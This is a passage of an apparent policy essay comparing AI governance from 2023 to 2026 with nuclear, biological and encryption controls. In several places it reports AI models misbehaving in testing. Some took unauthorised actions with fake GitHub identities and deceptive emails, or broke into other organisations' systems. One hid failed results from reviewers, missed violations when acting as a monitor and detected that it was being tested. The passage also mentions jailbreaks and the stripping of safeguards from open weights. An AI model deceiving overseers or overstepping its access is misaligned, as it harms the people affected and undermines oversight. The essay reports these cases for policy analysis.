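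Secrecy has already made the warnings harder to interpret. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades, while in a separate statement it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the matter was urgent and that he had been briefed but could not give all the details.

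The public has to take such warnings on trust from an agency that once deliberately weakened a standard. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this approach because he sees it as proactive. The agency's experience in 1979 suggests it would get more cooperation by explaining publicly what it reviews and why.

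### Openly released model weights

Among AI controls, limits on publishing model weights most resemble the old limits on encryption, because nobody can recall weights once they are published, just as nobody could recall PGP. Chip export controls instead apply to a physical product, which Vermeer considers much easier to govern.

The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule of January 2025 would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It exempted weights that a company had published. Without this exemption, the rule would have amounted to a ban on publishing, because anything on the internet is available abroad, which was the same difficulty the government had with PGP. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency studied open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication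 for the time being.

A government could control model weights more easily than encryption in one respect. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model, and officials know which ones they are. They could require tests before a company publishes its weights. The law may also be less of an obstacle. The judges who protected source code did so partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. American courts have not settled whether weights get the same protection.

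Encryption and open-weight AI models also differ in their balance of benefits and risks. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so the CRISIS committee could conclude that wider use would make the country safer overall. Open weights let outside researchers study a model and let small companies use it without depending on a large one, but they also let criminals run it where no company can monitor them or cut off their access. Users can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, much as Blaze could keep Clipper's encryption while disabling police access. A company therefore has to judge an open model by what it could do without its safeguards.

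Vermeer advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI that is widely accessible but dangerous. The export rules failed partly because they restricted American companies while foreign ones sold strong encryption. An American limit on open weights would have the same gap as long as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models. It could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability that only American models had, but only until a foreign developer released a model with the same ability.

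## What governments have done about AI, 2023–2026

Heads of government heard about the dangers of frontier AI directly from the people building it. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak later recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

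Governments have since adopted many measures on AI. Some affect how companies develop it and others only how people use it, but many simply give officials information. There is only limited evidence that any of them changed what companies build.

### Expert bodies inside government

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced what is now called the AI Security Institute. The institute tests leading models before companies release them, advises British and allied governments, and funds outside research. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies and that the institute has recruited skilled staff despite paying less than the private sector. Its success in recruiting is encouraging, because US congressional staff in the 1950s doubted that a separate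 nuclear regulator could attract enough experts.

The institute mainly informs government, but its tests have also changed some products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. OpenAI gave examples in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Its American counterpart found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

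Safeguards have also become harder to defeat. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models, an increase of about 40-fold. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, though companies had their own reasons to improve. Its testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

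The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. Its testing also carries risks. In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the institute gave models internet access and turned off some safeguards, and two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

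The United States set up its own institute in November 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

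Close contact with companies can make officials less independent. In a September 2026 letter published by the House of Commons, the chair of its science committee objected to Matt Clifford's plan to take a global lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research funding agency. Clifford had previously advised the prime minister on AI. The committee chair saw a clear conflict of interest because much of the research the agency funds involves AI.

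### American executive orders

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, which agreed in July and September 2023 to test their products before release, protect them against theft and share information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored the companies on what they had published (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The average company met about half the criteria, and most scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but outsiders had no way to know.

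Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used emergency powers to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share their safety test results. The order gave officials information during development but no power to stop it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 without needing a vote in Congress, which repealing the Atomic Energy Act would have required.

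On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that restored some early oversight. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Cameron (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026) calls the change drastic, though the signed text still rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

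Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency design secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly says it grants no power to create a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

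The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At METR's rate, AI models' time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days and nearly 80% in 90 days ($2^{3/3.6} \approx 1.8$). A month is therefore a modest delay, but it gives the government little time to investigate a surprising result.

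OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to a detailed version of the framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration has not published it. Nolan reports that companies were to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, which leaves little chance to influence their training. During the review, the framework would reportedly also limit use of the model by the company's own staff. Many earlier proposals had overlooked such internal use.

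The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry U.S. officials. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyberattack abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The review could therefore give defenders a short head start on a new ability, but an unreviewed open model with the same ability may be available within months.

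Critics of the framework disagree about what is wrong with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, objects that only the companies know the rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would have a civilian agency do the work in public. The main disputes over the atomic energy bills of 1945 and 1946 were also about civilian control and secrecy.

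On 29 September the White House presented an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

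The best evidence that the American reviews have affected releases is VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If the report is right, an officially voluntary process has delayed products, which neither the 2023 promises nor Biden's order is known to have done. But the government has not said which models it held back or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delays made anyone safer.

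### Laws for AI developers

Three laws now set rules specifically for companies that train the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations | Developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Much the same companies as in California |
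| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
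| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating development, because it requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. Most of the Act, however, concerns uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Its requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for developers of general models stayed on their original schedule, so the delay mainly affects how organisations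 use AI.

California's law, SB 53, is a milder version of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them write it themselves. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's.

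Companies including Anthropic have published frameworks to comply with SB 53. The law has also given outsiders a basis for challenging companies that break their commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards promised in its framework. OpenAI said it had complied. There is little evidence so far that the law has changed how any company trains its models, though private changes would be hard to see.

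Two details may limit the American laws. SB 53's duties for new models apply only to those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that figure. The European threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of them. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. Such incidents are valuable warnings, and nuclear regulators learned at Three Mile Island how dangerous it is to ignore near misses. But a company might have no duty to report incidents like these unless they met another part of California's definition.

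The penalties also differ greatly. California's maximum fine would equal about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, at about $75,000 a minute. A European fine of 3% of annual sales would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion.

China has required approval before release for longer than any of these governments. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. DeepSeek and its competitors grew under these rules, which shows that a government can require checks before release without destroying its industry. But the rules mostly cover content, including political content the government dislikes, so they provide little evidence about whether such checks can prevent catastrophes.

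The Trump administration and its allies have tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an order listed on the government's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* page as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* says the June order builds on the December one. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of lawsuits and lost money can discourage states from passing new ones.

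Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that the chances of strong AI legislation have risen considerably as a result. Voters would probably accept some of it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties. But legislators can't infer from this which law to pass, and Trump could veto a bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. A federal law could also replace state laws with weaker national ones, depending on what Democrats gave up to get it signed.

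### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An existing agency can act without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator of unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

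The FTC could base a case on a company's own statements. If a company tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then does not, the commission can treat the claim as deceptive. This could make voluntary promises partly enforceable, but it could also encourage companies to promise less, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause training. The commission can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no promise, but it has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

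The FTC's inquiry has produced no public finding against either company. It could still affect AI development, because the agency has previously made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, and its settlements often bind a company for 20 years. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry might force changes to the design of its models. A consumer protection agency is an awkward substitute for a specialised regulator, because it usually acts after the harm and employs far fewer people who can assess a frontier model.

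### Summits and the United Nations

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They commissioned an international scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

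The Seoul promises are probably the summits' clearest effect on companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that published one after Seoul, and METR later counted twelve companies that had done so in total. The promises had no means of enforcement. In 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, which is difficult to reconcile with what it had signed in Seoul.

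Later summits focused less on safety. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with sharing the benefits of AI and left safety measures voluntary. The growing number of signatures therefore does not show that governments agreed on more controls.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance to inform governments. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without recommending policies. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against them. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect companies or make rules, and there is no evidence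 yet that either has changed how anyone develops AI.

Scientists from rival countries still work together. In May 2026 researchers met in Singapore to discuss priorities for safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee that included Bengio and four members from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Lab, all taking part as individuals. Bohr would have approved of such exchanges, which spread knowledge that any government could use, but the participants had no authority to limit what their countries' companies build.

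### The letter to Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

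De Zoete and Burnikell argue that companies can already make bad behaviour rarer, but that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Companies also increasingly use AI to build AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. If this continues, AI systems will do more of the development, faster, while people become less able to monitor them. De Zoete and Burnikell are "highly uncertain", but believe that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them.

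The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra support the concern about monitoring. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. A company that relies on models to check other models could therefore miss many violations. The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so a company's tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

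The lack of a guaranteed method does not mean that people are about to lose control. Engineers cannot guarantee that a reactor will never melt down either, but physics helps them estimate the danger in advance. AI developers have no comparable physics, so the letter is a stronger argument for caution about the next generations of models than for alarm about current ones.

The warning also reached the top of government quickly. Burnham had the institute's letter published the day after it was dated, and cited it to a parliamentary committee that afternoon. By comparison, Einstein's letter took ten weeks to reach Roosevelt, and Briggs left the MAUD reports in a safe. This contrast is good evidence that a government benefits from having its own experts before it needs them, whatever it then does with their advice.

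Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will lead in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
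2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first aim would affect development most, but nobody knows how to meet it fully. If governments treated it as a strict condition, they would have to stop companies from building more capable models until researchers found a way to meet it, whereas companies could continue much as before if it were only an aspiration. To make the aim workable, governments would need to specify what evidence of control a developer must show before taking a particular step, such as letting AI run its own research without human approval.

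The second and third aims are more practical. European and American laws already require some disclosure, and the institute already tests models, although it cannot require testing. The fourth aim mostly concerns how people use AI, but keeping dangerous models from bad actors would also affect development, because it would limit which weights companies could publish. The proposal does not mention that conflict.

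Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute. The institute says it made agreements with Germany and with Australia's AI Safety Institute earlier in the year. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. Burnham promised that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

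The goal is to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold before then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The G20 is a sensible place to start an AI compact because its members include the United States, China and the European Union, where nearly all frontier models come from. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. ABC News notes that Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, the compact would not bind the government with the most influence over the leading companies.

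Unlike America with nuclear weapons in 1946, Britain has no lead in AI to protect, so other countries have less reason to suspect that its proposal is a trap. The lack of a lead also means that Britain has little to give up in exchange for their agreement. It can mainly offer the institute's expertise, which would be valuable for checking compliance once governments had agreed to rules.

Britain has not yet put such rules into law. In September 2026 Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping all possible interventions "under consideration". Darren Jones, a former minister, called that month for a treaty on superintelligence (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international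 principles to come before a British AI bill. Without waiting for the G20, Parliament could give the institute a legal right to examine models before their release in Britain, which would put part of the compact's third aim into practice. At present, a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop sending it models.

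## How the cases differ, and whether the nuclear comparison suits AI

Governments became involved with these technologies at very different stages. Britain and the United States began work on an atomic bomb more than five years before anyone had one, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect almost 25 years after the first test.

| Case | When government acted | Who held the technology | Scarce input to control? | Could others check compliance? | Result |
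|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1933–1940 | Scientists acted by themselves, starting 11 years before the first bomb | University physicists in several countries | No, only information | Yes, breaches appeared in print | Failed in 1939, worked within the US from 1940 |
| Warnings to governments, 1939–1942 | Almost six years before the first bomb | Universities, then governments | Partly: uranium ore | No agreement to check | Money for a bomb, with few conditions on its use |
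| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | Three years before the first bomb | US government | Yes: fissile material | No agreement to check | A bomb, which the Soviet Union matched in four years |
| Atomic Energy Act and licensing, from 1946 | One year after the first bomb, ten before commercial reactors | US government, then licensed companies | Yes: fissile material | Yes, through licences and inspectors | Civilian control, a fairly safe industry, slow growth from the 1970s |
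| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 11 months after the first bomb | US government | Yes: uranium | Only through inspections that Stalin opposed | No agreement |
| IAEA and NPT, 1957–1970 | 12 and 25 years after the first bomb | Three governments, later five | Yes: fissile material | Mostly, at declared sites | Far fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared |
| Genetic engineering and biological weapons, 1970s | Two years after the main laboratory method; decades after the first weapons | Universities; states with weapons programmes | No, microbes multiply | In funded laboratories, but not for weapons | Scientists largely kept their rules; the Soviet Union broke the treaty |
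| Encryption, from the 1970s | Export limits came first; talks with researchers began three years after public-key methods | Universities, companies and the NSA | No | Not for free software | Controls slowed strong encryption and mostly ended in 2000 |
| AI, 2023–2026 | Nine months after ChatGPT in China, nearly three years in the EU | A few private companies | Partly: advanced chips | Partly: large training runs, but not copied weights | Better-informed officials, little evidence of changed development |

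Acting early did not by itself produce control. The government action of 1939 led to a bomb with few limits on its use, while the NPT came very late but was one of the more successful measures. Where rules worked, someone could usually withhold something from violators, such as reactor fuel, a licence, a research grant or space in the main journal. Nine cases can't establish a general rule, especially when six concern one technology.

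AI shares features with several of these cases. Training the best models takes specialised chips, much as building a bomb takes fissile material. But private companies own the models, and anyone can copy a published one, as with encryption software. Critics of the nuclear comparison think private ownership and easy copying matter more than the need for chips.

### Objections to the comparison

Writing in AI Frontiers in June 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, described three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, nuclear technology's most important use is as a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is not itself a weapon and has uses in almost every sector. Second, nuclear controls work like an export cartel because suppliers hold indispensable materials, and AI has no true equivalent. Third, even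 one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

The point about generality counts most against an agency overseeing all AI, and less against proposals that cover only frontier models, as most nuclear-inspired ones do. Horowitz and Kahn also observe that training more physicists helps a country build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas someone can copy a model in minutes.

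The idea that nuclear weapons are all-or-nothing fits small countries better than great powers. A few bombs may be enough to deter an invasion of North Korea, but the handful that Truman had in 1946 gave the United States little leverage over Stalin.

Klyman and Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civilian and military use and that AI has none. They say enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel have no peaceful purpose. The same AI model, however, can help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

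The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than this suggests. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to reprocess fuel for power stations. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for either reactors or bombs, and enriching natural uranium to 4.5%, a common level for reactor fuel, takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical level for weapons.

A country can, however, buy its reactor fuel abroad and never own a plant that could make bomb material. The nearest equivalent in AI is using a model on its developer's servers, where the company keeps the weights and can cut a customer off. This is a weaker barrier, because a user who gets past the model's safeguards can do harm straight away, while ordinary reactor fuel needs more processing before anyone can make a bomb from it.

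Klyman and Piliero also stress how many organisations develop AI. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. Governments therefore have no monopoly to trade away, unlike the United States in 1946. But a state can still regulate companies on its own territory in ways that it cannot regulate a rival state.

According to Gibbons, the 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy" argues that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. This is a serious objection to racing, but the difference depends partly on policy, because companies choose how to release their models and a government could restrict that choice.

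The critics prefer other precedents. Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used technologies. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements on behaviour, like the American and Soviet navies' promise to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other. An AI version could require countries to announce large training runs and report dangerous incidents.

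These models suit ordinary uses of AI well. Airlines follow international standards partly because their aircraft have to land in other countries, and an AI company that wants foreign customers has a similar reason to comply. A government secretly training an AI system for cyberattacks has no such reason. For that case, nuclear arms control is still one of the few precedents for rivals checking each other's most dangerous programmes.

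### What the comparison can offer without a close likeness

Hatz argues that critics overlook much of what researchers do with nuclear history. In the 43 works the review covers, researchers use the comparison to supply concepts, warn about what not to do, and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to be very similar to nuclear technology. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

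Stafford and colleagues adapt the idea of a nuclear arms race. Their model of a technology race combines the fears behind an arms race with the rewards for being first in a patent race. They find that, whether or not AI is a weapon, spending more on safety can increase the danger because competitors respond by deploying immature systems sooner. They also find that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

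Permissive action links, electronic locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without a code, are another example. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they want the United States and China to share similar safety technology for AI. Hatz describes a study by Ding that found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. This suggests starting by sharing AI safety methods that a company can explain without exposing its models.

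The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether it leads to good policy. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so the sample consists largely of works by people who had already decided that nuclear history was worth learning from.

Making bold policies easier to discuss can also do harm. Nuclear history makes an international AI authority seem less outlandish, but it does the same for a second Manhattan Project, which is largely why Gibbons objects to the comparison. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, nevertheless prefers nuclear weapons to the Industrial Revolution as a parallel. The resemblances include brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions in the early years. These are similarities in how people behaved around a new technology, so they could hold even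 if the technologies had little else in common.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue more broadly that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that has called for an international AI safety body since May 2023. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

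Chemical weapons control, Üzümcü's field, is perhaps the best support for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, so private ownership need not prevent verification. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Governments also had less reason to keep these weapons than they have to keep advanced AI, because most armies had come to think poison gas had little military use.

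Other specialists would start with domestic rules. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that these are harder and more urgent than international rules, for both AI and nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act came before the NPT, which gives their view some support, though Burnham has chosen to start with international rules.

### Whether agreement needs an event like Hiroshima

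Poison gas, smallpox and the atomic bomb had all killed large numbers of people before states agreed on how to deal with them. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has not yet killed people on that scale. Several of the works Hatz reviews add that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb's after August 1945, and describe this as a major obstacle to an IAEA for AI.

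Hiroshima convinced people that the bomb was terribly destructive, but they did not agree about what to do. The Baruch Plan failed, and the bombing made Stalin more eager to get his own bomb. An AI disaster could have a similar effect. If one country's model shut down another's power grid, some governments would demand a ban, while others would want the model for themselves.

Some agreements did not need a disaster to prompt them. Biologists paused their experiments in 1974 because of risks that nobody had demonstrated. Forecasts also did much to bring about the NPT. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, forecast that eight more states might get the bomb by 1973 and that its cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. Four of the eight (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built bombs, though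 only China and Israel had them by 1973. American and Soviet diplomats began serious negotiations in 1965 without waiting to see whether the forecast was right.

McNamara's forecast was persuasive partly because people already knew what a nuclear bomb did to a city, so he only had to predict who would get one. People who warn about superintelligence have a harder case to make, because they have to predict both that someone will build it and what it would do.

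Smaller incidents have already had some effect. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) attributes the more intense debate to events such as Coxon's resignation and the models that had escaped their testing environments. American state legislators introduced about 370 measures on AI in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). Politicians therefore don't need mass deaths before they act, although the number of separate measures is little evidence that they agree on what to do.

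The harm from AI may also build up too slowly to produce a single shocking event. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares this gradual harm with nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war as smoke blocked out the sun. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the most dangerous parts of the arms race. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter. Scientists predicted it with computer models in the early 1980s, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said their work had influenced him. Governments may have to rely on similar predictions about AI, and face the same arguments about whether to believe them.

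An event like Hiroshima therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for international agreement. Still, AI has had no such event, so each government can choose which danger it prefers to worry about, and this makes agreement harder.

### Whether more capability stops adding value

Klyman and Piliero agree with Zaidi and Dafoe that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not level off. Nuclear advantages leveled off because of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

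Suppose a country has 100 separately hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 40,000 ($0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$). Building more warheads hardly helps an attacker that cannot find the launchers. Even one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

Better detection would help the attacker a great deal, though. The chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises to 37% if the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and to 90% if that chance is 99.9%. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such an attack possible. AI might therefore also remove the point at which nuclear advantages level off.

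Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed this with Rodriguez in March 2026. AI might help an attacker by finding every weapon at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or improving missile defences. They think it probably won't remove the ability to retaliate. Submarines are hard to find because light and radio waves barely travel through seawater, and more intelligence cannot change that. The defender can also use AI to hide its weapons or protect its networks. But the calculation above may make deterrence look safer than it is, because a cyberattack that disabled all the launchers together would not have to succeed 100 separate times.

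In areas other than nuclear war, more capable AI might bring military and economic gains for a long time, though the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe would slow them. For example, a country could have an excellent drone design long before it had a million drones. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would remove these limits.

The levelling-off also restrained the superpowers less than the theory suggests, since they went on building warheads until 1986. Its main benefit was that neither side had to match the other exactly to feel safe. If AI has no such levelling-off, a country that falls slightly behind may fear that it will soon be helpless, and will find it harder to accept any limit that leaves its rival ahead.

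### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

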